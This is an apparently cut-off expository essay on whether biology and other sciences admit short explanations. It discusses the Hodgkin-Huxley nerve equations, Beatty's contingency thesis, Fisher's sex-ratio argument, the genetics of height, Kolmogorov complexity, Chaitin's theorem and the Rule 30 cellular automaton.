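Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, two physiologists at Cambridge, approached the problem from the other side. They worked with a nerve fibre of the squid that is about half a millimetre thick, wide enough to push a wire into. An electronic circuit held the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a fixed value while they measured the current. By replacing the sodium in the surrounding seawater they could tell how much of the current consisted of sodium ions and how much of potassium. They repeated this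 at many voltages, found formulas that fitted the measurements, and published the result in 1952:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt}=I-\bar g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na})-\bar g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K)-\bar g_L\,(V-E_L).$$

$V$ is the voltage, measured from its resting value, and $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are the currents of sodium, of potassium and of everything else. Each $\bar g$ is a maximum conductance, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the membrane lets the ions through. Each has an equation of its own, such as

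$$\frac{dn}{dt}=\alpha_n(V)(1-n)-\beta_n(V)\,n ,$$

with rates that depend on the voltage. The rate $\beta_n$, for instance, is $0.125\,e^{-V/80}$ per millisecond when $V$ is in millivolts. Nobody derived those numbers from a deeper theory; they fit the squid. There are some twenty such constants in all. Even the fourth power of $n$ was a compromise. Hodgkin and Huxley remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but that the improvement wasn't worth the complication.

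These equations describe how a nerve impulse rises and falls. A small rise in voltage increases $m$ within a fraction of a millisecond, so sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further, which increases $m$ again. More slowly, $h$ falls and shuts off the sodium, while $n$ rises and lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. For a short time afterwards, $h$ is still low and $n$ is still high, so the nerve is hard to excite.

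So far Hodgkin and Huxley had only described currents at voltages they held fixed, which never happens in a living squid. To test their equations, they had to let the voltage vary and calculate the result. The equations have no closed-form solution, so Huxley solved them in small time steps, using a hand-cranked calculating machine because Cambridge's computer was out of service. For an impulse travelling along the fibre, he first had to guess its speed. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage eventually headed towards plus or minus infinity, and he started again with a better guess. This took about three weeks. The speed that worked was 18.8 metres per second, compared with the 21.2 they had measured in the fibre.

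An error of 11 per cent is large compared with the errors for Newton's law or helium, but none of the constants came from measurements of a moving impulse. The calculations also gave roughly the right height and shape of the pulse, the threshold for firing, the period of reduced excitability afterwards and the amounts of sodium and potassium exchanged. They also reproduced the known effect that a nerve can fire when a current that had been inhibiting it is switched off. Some predictions were wrong. In the equations, a steady current of the right strength makes the fibre fire repeatedly, but later experimenters found that a real squid fibre usually fires once or a few times and then stops.

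The Hodgkin-Huxley model lacks the elegance of the comma-free code. Its equations fit on half a page, but much of that is numbers measured in a squid, and physiologists who want to describe another kind of nerve cell have to measure again and often add further currents. Philosophers still dispute whether the equations explain the nerve impulse or only describe it. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the good fit was not evidence for any particular mechanism in the membrane. But decades later, potassium channels were found to have four matching parts, which is consistent with the fourth power of $n$ in the equations.

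### Crick's warning

In his memoir *What Mad Pursuit* (1988), Crick wrote that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler explanation, is useful in physics but can be "a very dangerous implement in biology". His reason, quoted in *The Happiness of Pursuit* (Los Angeles Times, 1988), was that a process that looks hopelessly complicated to a physicist may have been the simplest one available, because nature could only build on what was already there. The fly's stripes fit this well, and so does the copying of DNA, which Crick brought up in a 1993 interview. The idea that each strand serves as the pattern for a new one is simple. But to carry it out, Crick explains in *Elegance and beauty in scientific theories*, the cell lays down a bit of RNA, attaches DNA to the end of it, cuts the RNA out again and fills the hole, while other proteins unwind the helix.

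He also tried to explain the exceptions. DNA looks simple, he said, because it goes back nearly to the origin of life, when things had to be simple. But age doesn't reliably tell biologists where to expect elegant answers. The genetic code is also very old, and an elegant answer failed there. Turing's mechanism turned up in the hand, which evolved much later, though the mechanism itself may be much older.

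The evidence supports Crick's warning if it means that one should not believe a biological theory because it is neat. Turing's equations are as neat for the fly as for the hand, and only experiments on enhancers and limb buds showed that they apply to the hand and not the fly. The warning is less convincing as advice against proposing neat theories. The comma-free code was wrong, but it ruled out a protein made from UUU, so one experiment could refute it four years after publication. Theorists who hoped that Turing was right about flies worked out when a system makes stripes rather than spots, which was later useful in studying fish. Rashevsky's theory of cells did less for biology than either because it gave experimenters so little to look for.

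Four famous cases can't show how often elegance misleads biologists. People remember the comma-free code because it was elegant and wrong, and Hodgkin and Huxley's theory because it was right, while hundreds of duller theories, both right and wrong, have been forgotten. The theories also differed in what they were meant to explain. Crick and his co-authors tried to derive a fact about all living things from logic and one assumption about how cells read the genetic code. Hodgkin and Huxley tried to explain only the behaviour of one membrane in one animal, and they had measured that membrane before they wrote their theory.

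## The argument that evolution leaves few general laws

Crick thought that biology was untidy because nature could only build on what was already there. In the 1990s John Beatty, an American philosopher of biology, argued on similar grounds that biology has no laws of its own. If he is right, biologists won't find a counterpart to Newton's law of gravitation, because evolution doesn't produce such laws.

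The conclusion that biology has few general laws is older than the argument from evolution. In 1959 Smart, in *Can Biology Be an Exact Science?*, considered the statement that albino mice always breed true, meaning that their young are also albino. A mouse is by definition an animal on a certain branch of the family tree of life on earth, so the statement is only about earth. If we instead define a mouse by its properties, such as having four legs, the statement may well be false, because an animal somewhere in a very large universe could have all these properties and not breed true.

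Smart compared biology with radio engineering. Turning the left-hand knob on a certain make of radio usually produces a squeak, but not if a wire is loose or the factory has mixed up the connections. Engineers apply the laws of electricity to a wiring diagram rather than look for laws of radios, and Smart thought that biologists likewise apply physics and chemistry to what they know about how organisms are built. Physicists use observations to test laws, but biologists are usually less sure of an organism's structure than of the laws they apply to it.

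The comparison doesn't explain why organisms are wired as they are, or why life elsewhere shouldn't have the same wiring. Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, answers with three premises:

1. A generalisation about living things either follows from mathematics, physics and chemistry or describes something that evolution produced.
2. Evolution could have produced something else, and it can still undo what it has produced.
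3. A law of nature must hold by necessity and can't depend on accidents of that kind.

The generalisations peculiar to biology are therefore not laws. Beatty's most important test case is Gregor Mendel's law of segregation. A plant or animal that reproduces sexually has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and puts one into each egg or sperm. According to Mendel's law, half of these cells receive one copy and half receive the other.

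### Products of evolution

The way an organism makes eggs or sperm is inherited. Some genes help to divide the organism's two copies of each gene evenly among them, and others bias the split, so natural selection can make even splits more or less common. Beatty therefore counts Mendel's law, like the statement that humans have little body hair, as a description of something that evolved.

The same goes for a basic principle of evolutionary theory, the Hardy–Weinberg law, which biologists derive from Mendel's. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the copies of a gene in a large population are of one version, that mating is random and that no version helps its owner to survive or reproduce. Let $k$ be the share of eggs and sperm that receive this version when a parent has one copy of each. In the next generation the fraction is

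$$p' = p^2+2p(1-p)k .$$

If $k$ is one half, as Mendel's law requires, $p'$ equals $p$ and the frequency stays the same. If $k$ is 0.95, a version rises from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent in one generation, even though it does not benefit its carriers. The rules of evolution therefore depend partly on $k$, a trait that itself evolves.

In *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, Sober (1997) argues that not everything in biology fits this pattern. Mendel's law depends on whatever conditions among our distant ancestors led to even segregation. But the longer statement "if those conditions hold at some time, then even segregation will hold afterwards" could be true even if the conditions had never occurred. Beatty says that evolution caused even segregation, and Sober replies that scientists who find a cause normally expect some general statement of this kind to underlie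 it.

The best example is an argument about why so many species have roughly equal numbers of males and females. Charles Darwin proposed an explanation in 1871 but withdrew it three years later, deciding it was "safer to leave its solution to the future". Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* recounts that Carl Düsing worked out the algebra in 1884 and that Ronald Fisher added the resources needed to raise the young in 1930.

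Suppose that a generation of 200 males and 300 females has 1,000 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males average 5 children each and the females about 3.3. A mother in the previous generation who had six sons could therefore expect 30 grandchildren, and one who had six daughters could expect 20. A mother whose six children matched the general mix could expect 24. Mothers who tend to have sons therefore leave more descendants, and if their sons and daughters inherit the tendency, males become more common. The advantage disappears once there are 250 of each sex, because sons and daughters then average four children each, and a mother of six can expect 24 grandchildren whatever the mix.

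In general, if $m$ males and $f$ females have $N$ children, a son is worth $N/m$ grandchildren and a daughter $N/f$, so the rarer sex is always worth more. This remains true when a few males father most of the young, because only the averages matter. Fisher's addition was that selection equalises what parents spend on the two sexes, not their numbers. If a son costs $c_m$ to raise and a daughter $c_f$, the balance is at

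$$m\,c_m=f\,c_f .$$

Where a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, there will be twice as many daughters as sons. The argument also shows when to expect a different ratio. William Hamilton pointed out in 1967 that if brothers mate only with their sisters, a mother does best by having mostly daughters, since extra sons would only compete with one another.

Fisher's argument doesn't mention particular animals, genes or planets. Sober (2000), in *What Is Evolutionary Theory?*, remarks that if life in a distant galaxy satisfies the assumptions, an even sex ratio must evolve there too. This follows from mathematics alone. Astronomers had to check that gravity doesn't weaken with the cube of the distance, because it might have, but nobody needs to check that 1,000 divided by 200 is 5. Beatty's first premise excludes mathematical truths, so he can accept Fisher's argument and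 still say that biology has no laws. Sober agrees that evolution has no laws that we learn from observation, but sees no reason why a law must be learned that way.

Marc Lange and Alexander Rosenberg doubt that a statement can be true by mathematics alone and also identify a cause. In *Can There be A Priori Causal Models of Natural Selection?* (2011), they argue that Sober has not shown that his examples do both. According to Elgin and Sober's *Causal, A Priori True, and Explanatory* (2014), Lange and Rosenberg concede that some causal truths can be known without observation. What to call such statements matters less to whether biology has short explanations than the fact that a few lines of algebra account for a pattern found in a vast number of unrelated species.

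It is less clear how often biologists can find arguments like Fisher's. Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, objects that the single letter $I$ hides everything that makes biology difficult. For Mendel's law, $I$ stands for the mutations that happened to arise, the advantages they brought, the competing pressures, and the absence of chance events that would have overwhelmed them. A small change to any of these might have produced a different outcome. Fisher's argument is short because it needs few conditions. Biologists also have many mathematically correct models in which sexual reproduction is an advantage, and others in which it is a disadvantage, but Sober complains that none matches the actual mix of sexual and asexual species.

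Another way to defend Mendel's law is to restate it as a claim about genes, that any organism with certain genes, in a suitable environment, will divide its gene copies evenly. Kenneth Waters developed this idea, and David Hull had suggested something similar in the 1970s. Beatty allows that such statements might be laws. But a gene's effect depends on the other genes around it, which also evolve, so the statement has to list more and more of the reactions that lead from the genes to the trait. He says that once the statement is detailed enough to have no exceptions, it belongs to chemistry.

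### Other outcomes

Beatty calls biological generalisations contingent partly because evolution can undo the regularities it has produced. Mendel's law has many exceptions. In fruit flies, males with one copy of a stretch of chromosome called Segregation Distorter pass it on to 95 per cent or more of their offspring, because most of the sperm without it fail to develop. The Krebs cycle, a series of eight chemical reactions by which most oxygen-using organisms get energy from food, also has exceptions, since some microbes can bypass two stages. The reactions are ordinary chemistry and happen the same way everywhere, given the right enzymes and temperature, but how many organisms use them depends on evolutionary history.

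Sober and Marc Ereshefsky reply that an exception need not make a law false. A parachutist doesn't refute the law of free fall, which applies only when gravity is the only force acting. Likewise, Mendel's law may not apply to these flies. Beatty answers that biologists normally state the law for all sexual organisms, which include fruit flies. To exempt the flies, biologists would have to restate the law, for example by saying that equal segregation evolves wherever circumstances favour it.

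He answers that version with a stronger kind of contingency. Evolution can reach different results from the same starting point under the same pressures, because useful mutations arise in no fixed order and most problems have several solutions. Darwin found that orchids, which he believed had a common ancestor, had adapted different parts of the flower to get insects to carry pollen. Bergmann's rule says that within a species of warm-blooded animals, the races in colder places are larger. The usual explanation is that a large body has less surface for its volume and so loses heat more slowly. But thicker fur and burrowing also save heat, and the rule has many exceptions.

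This argument is convincing for Bergmann's rule but less so for Mendel's law. Beatty asks whether anyone can rule out another arrangement that would serve the same function as even segregation, but he doesn't describe one.

Experiments with bacteria can partly show how repeatable evolution is. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain and kept them in identical conditions, freezing samples as he went. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells, so much of the outcome was repeatable. But after about 31,000 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical in the growth medium that this species can't normally use when oxygen is present. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that when they restarted that population from its frozen samples, some of the restarted populations evolved the ability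 again, but only those from generation 20,000 or later. This suggests that an earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve. Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues later obtained citrate-eaters within 100 generations by selecting for them directly. So how contingent an outcome is depends on the conditions as well as the organism.

Beatty accepts that contingency comes in degrees. The genetic code is an extreme case, because once organisms depended on it, almost any change would have altered many proteins at once. But he points out that mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food, use slightly different codes.

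### What a law may depend on

The last premise concerns the word "law". Philosophers often illustrate it with two statements that are presumably both true: no solid sphere of enriched uranium is a hundred metres across, and no solid sphere of gold is either. The statement about uranium holds as a matter of law, because that much uranium would explode, while the one about gold just happens to be true. On Beatty's view, the generalisations of biology are like the one about gold.

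Mitchell rejects the choice between law and accident. She argues that everything we learn from observation depends on conditions that might have been otherwise, and that laws differ from accidents in how stable those conditions are and how strongly they determine the result. Her example from physics is Fourier's law, under which heat flows through a material in proportion to the difference in temperature. The law describes our universe only because the universe isn't all at one temperature, a condition that goes back to its first few minutes and is unlikely to change soon.

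The example isn't ideal, because Fourier's law would still hold in a universe with no differences in temperature. It would correctly predict that no heat flows. A better example is the rule that a dropped stone gains 9.8 metres per second every second. This rule depends on the earth's mass and size, which are accidents of how the planet formed, and it is false on the moon, but engineers still rely on it. Mitchell advises asking how widely any generalisation applies and how firmly it holds, and expecting most of physics to do better than most of biology on both counts.

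A physicist could answer that the rule about stones follows from a deeper law that does hold on the moon, while Bergmann's rule follows from no such law. But Beatty leaves open whether even the deepest laws of physics depend on how the universe developed. Other philosophers' answers depend on how they define a law. Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, finds statistical laws throughout biology and even in history, and thinks that Beatty's basic commitments allow them. Kim (2012), in *Against Laws in the Special Sciences*, allows no laws outside fundamental physics, which puts biology in the same position as geology and much of chemistry.

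Mitchell is right that a contingent regularity can still be useful, but Beatty's argument remains a problem for anyone who wants short explanations in biology. A regularity that depends on an accident is safe to use only if we also state where the accident happened. For falling stones we need only add "on earth", but for Mendel's law we need a growing list of genes and species.

### Mechanisms

Biologists explain a great deal without citing general laws. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed that biologists usually do this by describing a mechanism, which consists of parts and their activities, organised so that a starting condition regularly leads to a result. One of their examples is how a nerve cell passes a signal to its neighbour. An electrical impulse reaches the end of the nerve fibre and opens channels that let in calcium. The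 calcium makes small packets of a chemical merge with the cell's outer membrane and release the chemical, which drifts across a narrow gap and attaches to the next cell.

This explanation works like Smart's wiring diagram. A pharmacologist can use it to work out where to interfere and what will happen if a part fails, and it doesn't have to be true of all possible nerve cells. It can be short if it leaves boxes to fill in later, as when a textbook says that cells copy DNA into RNA and use the RNA to make protein. Machamer, Darden and Craver distinguish an outline whose boxes biologists know how to fill from a sketch whose boxes hide gaps in their knowledge.

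Craver applied this standard to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which are widely admired in neuroscience. In *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006) and later work, he argued that the equations described the nerve impulse accurately but didn't explain it, because Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted them to measurements without knowing what in the membrane was changing. On this view, the explanation came when biologists found the ion channels, proteins with a pore that opens and closes. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels in 1976.

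Hodgkin and Huxley's own warning supported Craver. The philosopher Marcel Weber replied that physics provides the explanation, since ions move because of differences in voltage and concentration, and the equations apply the laws of that movement to the special case of a squid's nerve. This is close to Smart's view of biology. Craver answered that those laws can't explain why the membrane lets more sodium through at one moment than at another, which is what makes nerves distinctive.

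Arnon Levy offered a different defence in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014), where he argued that Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecules on purpose. A patch of membrane contains many tiny gates, and explaining the voltage of the whole fibre requires knowing how many are open, but not what they are made of.

Levy seems right about the impulse. One can use the equations to work out why the voltage rises and falls, why a nerve is briefly hard to excite afterwards, and what would happen with less sodium in the seawater. Those answers did not change when biologists found the channels. But Craver is right that biologists had to know about the channels to explain why the membrane's conductance changes with voltage, which the equations take as given.

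### Organised complexity

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver directed the natural sciences programme of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had funded Rashevsky. His paper *Science and Complexity*, published that year, suggested that science had dealt with the easy problems, those with very few parts and those with very many. Weaver used billiard balls as an example. Physicists had long been able to calculate the path of one ball on a table and, with more trouble, the paths of two or three. With ten or fifteen, the calculation becomes unmanageable. With millions of balls on an enormous table, the problem becomes easier again if one wants only averages, such as how many balls hit the cushion each second. Insurers and physicists who study gases rely on such averages.

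Weaver placed problems of "organized complexity" between the two. These involve a moderate number of factors that depend on one another, such as why an evening primrose opens when it does or why salt water fails to quench thirst. Averages do not answer such questions, because the answers depend on how the parts fit together. The number of factors matters less to his division than their connections. A cell has far more than fifteen kinds of molecule, but it belongs in the middle category because they are organised. Weaver hoped that computers and teams of scientists from different fields would make progress on such problems within fifty years.

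In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that theories in this middle region would often give only an "explanation of the principle". With such a theory, we can predict what sort of pattern will appear under certain general conditions, but we never know enough of the particulars to predict the details. His main example was natural selection. Nobody can use it to calculate which species will exist in a million years, but it does rule out some outcomes. Horses will not suddenly give birth to foals with wings, and cutting a paw off every dog for generations will not produce puppies without that paw.

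Turing's theory of patterns explains a principle in this sense. It predicts that new stripes will appear between the old ones as a fish grows, but not exactly where each will start. Hayek accepted that such a theory is harder to refute because it allows many outcomes, but he thought scientists who insisted on precise predictions everywhere would have to avoid some subjects altogether. This is a fair defence of natural selection, which still rules out some outcomes, such as a horse giving birth to a winged foal. The same argument could also be used to defend a theory like Rashevsky's, so anyone who claims to explain only the principle ought to say what it rules out.

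### The genetics of height

Beatty found further support for his thesis in how biologists argue. They usually ask how many cases each theory of ageing or of the origin of species covers, and seldom which theory is the true one. Newton, by contrast, advised giving the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. Sober objected that physicists also find that both gravity and air resistance affect a falling feather, and they don't conclude that they have no laws. Mitchell adds that biologists need several theories for two reasons. Sometimes different organisms do the same job by different mechanisms, as when bacteria and elephants switch their genes on and off. At other times, many causes combine in each case.

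Human height is the best-studied example of causes that combine. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Loïc Yengo and colleagues (2022) pooled data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 statistically independent variants, one-letter differences in DNA that go with differences in height. These fall into 7,209 stretches of DNA that together cover about a fifth of the genome. In people of European ancestry, who made up most of the sample, the variants account for 40 per cent of the variation in height, or about 0.003 per cent each on average. A typical common variant changes a person's height by less than a millimetre.

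The causes vary widely. Some of the variants lie near genes for cartilage, others lie near genes for hormones or for signals between cells, and many have no known function. In people of other ancestries, the list accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation, largely because populations with different histories differ in how common the variants are and in which neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together.

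The list is also incomplete. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues (2025) used the whole genomes of 347,630 people in Britain to study 34 traits and diseases. On average, they could account for about 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from how closely relatives resemble each other. Rare variants, each carried by fewer than one in a hundred copies of the genome, contributed about 20 of those percentage points. Including them brings the total closer to what family studies had suggested, but it also adds more causes to the list.

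One might take this as proof that height has no short theory, and for a theory that names the causes it nearly is. Yet Fisher had published a short theory of traits like height in 1918, before anyone had found a single one of these variants. He assumed that a large number of genes each add or subtract a little. Sums of many small, independent amounts form a bell curve, and children resemble their parents to a degree that one can calculate. A later result in the same tradition says that if the parents in a group differ from the population's average by $S$, their children will on average differ from it by

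$$R=h^2S ,$$

where $h^2$ is the share of the variation that comes from genetic effects that add up. Family studies put $h^2$ for height at about 0.8. If the parents are 10 centimetres taller than average for their sex, the children will on average be about 8 centimetres taller than average for theirs, provided the two generations grow up in similar conditions. Animal breeders have used the formula for decades without knowing which genes they were selecting.

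Rosenberg argued in 1994 that natural selection makes life too complicated for us to find laws, because so many different physical structures can do the same job. Sober replied that we can still understand a property that takes many physical forms, and gave fitness as an example. A fit zebra, a fit dandelion and a fit bacterium have almost nothing physical in common, but biologists have general and useful theories about fitness.

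Smart thought that averaging could produce simple laws for gases but not for organisms, because only the parts of a gas are alike. But the factors that affect height also differ from one another, and Fisher's theory requires only that their effects roughly add up and that no single one dominates. Averaging fails when the parts depend heavily on one another. In the fruit fly embryo, a mutation that removes the protein Giant lets the second stripe spread forward, and small contributions from the other genes don't add up to compensate for the loss.

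## What can be proved about the absence of a short description

Biologists have found no short list of the genetic causes of height, and physicists have found no formula for the three-dimensional Ising magnet, but this doesn't prove that none exists. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a short description doesn't exist, but only after they define "description" exactly, and what they can prove depends heavily on the definition.

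The most general meaning of "short description" comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at in the 1960s. Let a string $x$ of 0s and 1s represent the object, and let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$, in a fixed programming language whose programs are also strings of 0s and 1s. Chibbaro and Vulpiani illustrate this with toy programs. A row of $N$ ones needs only "write 1, $N$ times", and an alternating row needs only "write 10, $N/2$ times". These programs barely grow as $N$ grows, because a number in the millions takes only about twenty bits to write down. If a string has no pattern, the shortest program has to list its digits one by one, so it is about as long as the string.

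### Counting programs

Nearly all strings are of this last kind. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits. A program more than 20 bits shorter than such a string has at most 979 bits, and the number of programs that short is at most

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{979}=2^{980}-1 .$$

There are fewer than $2^{980}$ programs shorter than 980 bits, and each prints at most one string. The share of 1,000-bit strings that have such a program is therefore less than $2^{980}/2^{1000}=2^{-20}$, or fewer than one in a million. This holds for any programming language and any level of programming skill. For the same reason, no compression software can shorten every file.

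The complexity of a particular string does depend on the language, but only up to a point. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are two languages that can each express any computation. Someone can write an interpreter in $A$, a program that reads programs written in $B$ and carries them out. Attaching this interpreter to the shortest $B$ program for $x$ gives an $A$ program for $x$, so

$$K_A(x)\le K_B(x)+c ,$$

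where $c$ is roughly the length of the interpreter and is the same for every $x$. The same holds the other way round, with another constant. For a file of a billion bits, a difference of some thousands of bits hardly matters. For a string of 100 bits it matters more than anything else, since one could design a language in which that string has a one-bit program.

This protection applies only to languages that can express any program. Nobody can write an interpreter in a language of formulas, which is one reason why the existence of a closed form depends on which functions are permitted.

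### Chaitin's theorem

To find the complexity of a given string, one might try every program in order of length until one prints it. But some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. A short program that has run for a year without printing the string might still print it tomorrow. One can prove that a string has a short program by producing the program, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every short candidate.

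In the early 1970s Chaitin showed that, beyond a certain length, nobody can prove that a particular string has no shorter description. The argument uses a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check, and assumes that the system is consistent. The usual axioms of mathematics are an example, if they are consistent. A program can search all possible proofs in the system, shortest first, for one that proves a statement of the form "the complexity of $x$ is greater than 20,000". If it finds one, it prints that $x$ and stops.

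Most of this program consists of the axioms, the proof checker and the search loop, which would be the same for any other number. Suppose that they take 10,000 bits. The number 20,000 takes 15 more. If the search succeeded, a program of about 10,015 bits would have printed a string that was proved to need more than 20,000. The system could also prove that the program prints this string, by following its steps, so it would prove two statements that contradict each other. A consistent system can't do that, so it can't prove that any string needs more than 20,000 bits.

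The figure of 10,000 bits is made up, but every formal system has some such limit, and stronger axioms don't remove it. One could take a million-bit string and add the axiom that its complexity is above 900,000 bits, but the axiom has to contain the string. The search program then becomes about a million bits longer too, so the contradiction disappears.

The counting argument shows that if you toss a fair coin a million times, the odds are more than a million to one that no program more than 20 bits shorter than the record can produce it. Yet Chaitin's theorem implies that no one can prove this about your particular record from the usual axioms. Someone who believes that a genome or a trained neural network has no short description, in this general sense, may well be right but has no prospect of proving it.

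### Formulas that do not exist

Mathematicians can prove much more about restricted languages. Joseph Liouville, who showed that the pendulum's elliptic integrals have no elementary formula, found a general reason in the 1830s. If an elementary function has an elementary integral, that integral contains only functions already present in the original, apart from some added multiples of logarithms. This limits what one has to search. For a function $g(x)\,e^{h(x)}$, where $g$ and $h$ are ratios of polynomials and $h$ is not constant, an elementary integral exists only if some ratio of polynomials $r$ satisfies

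$$r'+h'r=g ,$$

and the integral is then $r\,e^{h}$.

The bell curve has the shape $e^{-x^2}$, for which the condition is $r'-2xr=1$. If $r$ is a nonzero polynomial, $2xr$ contains a higher power of $x$ than $r'$ does, so that power doesn't cancel and the left side can't equal 1. If $r$ is a fraction whose denominator vanishes at some point, real or complex, then $r'$ grows faster than $2xr$ near that point, so the left side again can't equal 1. The area under part of the bell curve therefore has no elementary formula. For the similar function $x\,e^{-x^2}$, the condition is $r'-2xr=x$, which the constant $r=-\tfrac12$ satisfies, so the integral is $-\tfrac12e^{-x^2}$.

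Around 1970 Robert Risch turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure that, with some technical provisos, decides whether any given elementary function has an elementary integral. This is possible because formulas have no loops and we can track how differentiation changes each of their parts. But the procedure applies only to formulas. The area under the bell curve has no elementary formula, yet statisticians have given it a name, the error function, and a short program calculates it to any accuracy.

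Another way to restrict a language is to ban open-ended loops. Ruffini (2016), in *Models, Networks and Algorithmic Complexity*, points out that a program always stops if the number of times it can repeat something is fixed in advance. One can then find the shortest program for any string by trying them all. This soon becomes impractical, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try. A language that allows open-ended loops may also have a shorter program for the same string.

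### Coin tosses

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that reproduces it exactly, but an explanation often doesn't need to reproduce every detail. The record of a million fair coin tosses is about as complex as a million bits can be, yet its statistical law fits in one line: each toss is independent and has an even chance of coming up heads. Shuffling the letters of a genome at random would probably make it harder to compress, even though it would destroy the structure that biologists want to explain.

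In the 1970s Kolmogorov suggested a better measure, which uses a description in two parts. The first part is a model, which describes a set of strings that includes $x$. The second part identifies $x$ within the set, which takes $\log_2$ of the number of members, in bits. Suppose a biased coin gives 900,000 heads in a million tosses. The model "all records with 900,000 heads" takes a few dozen bits to describe, and picking out the actual record takes about 469,000 more.

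| A million binary digits | Model | Further bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| All ones | "all ones" | 0 |
| The start of π | a short program for π | 0 |
| Tosses of the biased coin | "900,000 heads" | about 469,000 |
| Tosses of a fair coin | "any record" | 1,000,000 |

All of these strings have a short model, although their Kolmogorov complexity ranges from almost nothing to about a million bits.

A two-part description could trivially put the whole string into the model and leave nothing for the second part. Ruffini describes how to find the proper dividing line. He gives the model more and more bits, each time choosing the smallest set containing the string that the model can describe. While the model is capturing real regularities, each added bit can save many bits in the second part. Eventually the model is only copying data, and each added bit saves just one. The model should end where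 this copying begins. Ruffini's example is a large, disordered stack of pictures of a hand. The rules for drawing a hand in a given position belong in the model, while the positions and backgrounds belong in the second part if they follow no pattern.

This resembles the way physicists separate laws from initial conditions, and it fits explanation better than a single number does. It also allows a choice of how much to explain. Fisher's theory of height is a short model that leaves much about any one person unspecified, while the map of 12,111 genetic variants is far longer and leaves less unspecified. Chaitin's theorem still applies, so no general procedure can find the best model for every string. Statisticians therefore choose a family of models beforehand and look for the one that gives the shortest total description, a method that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978 as minimum description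 length.

### Rule 30

The digits of π look random, although a short program can print them. In the early 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram found an even simpler source of apparently random digits. He was studying cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all update together at each step according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^8=256$ rules.

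Under Rule 30, a cell takes the value of its left neighbour, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. These are the first steps from a single 1:

```
step 0    0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 1    0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 2    0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
step 3    0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
step 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

At step 1 the middle cell and both its neighbours are 1, so the middle cell changes to 0 at step 2, the opposite of its left neighbour's value at step 1. At step 2 the left neighbour is 1 and the other two cells are 0, so the middle cell is 1 at step 3, the same as its left neighbour's value at step 2.

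The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues without any visible pattern. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that the first billion digits contain 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros. His statistical tests found no significant departure from randomness, and his company's software used the rule for years to generate random numbers. But the Kolmogorov complexity of those billion digits is tiny, because a program that generates them needs only the rule and the number of steps. Someone who had only the digits would probably conclude, wrongly, that they have no short description.

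Rule 30 seems to have no shortcut. A computer that runs the rule step by step has to work out about half a trillion cells to find the millionth digit. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome substantially faster than running it step by step. He suspects that Rule 30 is such a process, and one of his prizes is for settling whether a computer can find the $n$th digit in substantially fewer than $n$ steps. Being irreducible is different from having no short rule. An irreducible process can have a very short rule, but someone who knows the rule still has to wait for the computation to produce the outcome.

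A slight change to Rule 30 makes a shortcut possible. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the left, middle and right cells, the new value under Rule 30 is the remainder when $p+q+r+qr$ is divided by 2. Leaving out $qr$ gives Rule 150. Under Rule 150, counting the starting row as the first, the $n$th digit in the column next to the middle is 0 if $n$ written in binary ends in an even number of zeros, and 1 if it ends in an odd number. A million ends in six zeros in binary, so the millionth digit is 0.

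Mathematicians have proved little about Rule 30. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that at most one column of the pattern can ever start repeating. Two neighbouring columns determine everything to their left, so if both repeated, the whole pattern on that side would repeat too, and it doesn't. Nobody has proved that the middle column never starts repeating. Condrey (2026) proves in a preprint, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, that no column can settle on a single value forever. For the value 1, this already followed from Jen's work. It is still unknown whether the middle column eventually alternates between 0 and 1.

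As with integrals, restricting the language makes it possible to prove more. One restricted language consists of machines with a fixed number of internal states that read $n$ in binary, last digit first, and then output the $n$th digit of a sequence. Four states are enough for the column in Rule 150. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this kind for Rule 30's middle column would need at least 8,191 states, if one exists. The proof uses only the first 131,072 digits, which are enough to identify 8,191 situations that each require a different state. This excludes small machines but not other kinds of shortcut.

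### Rule 110

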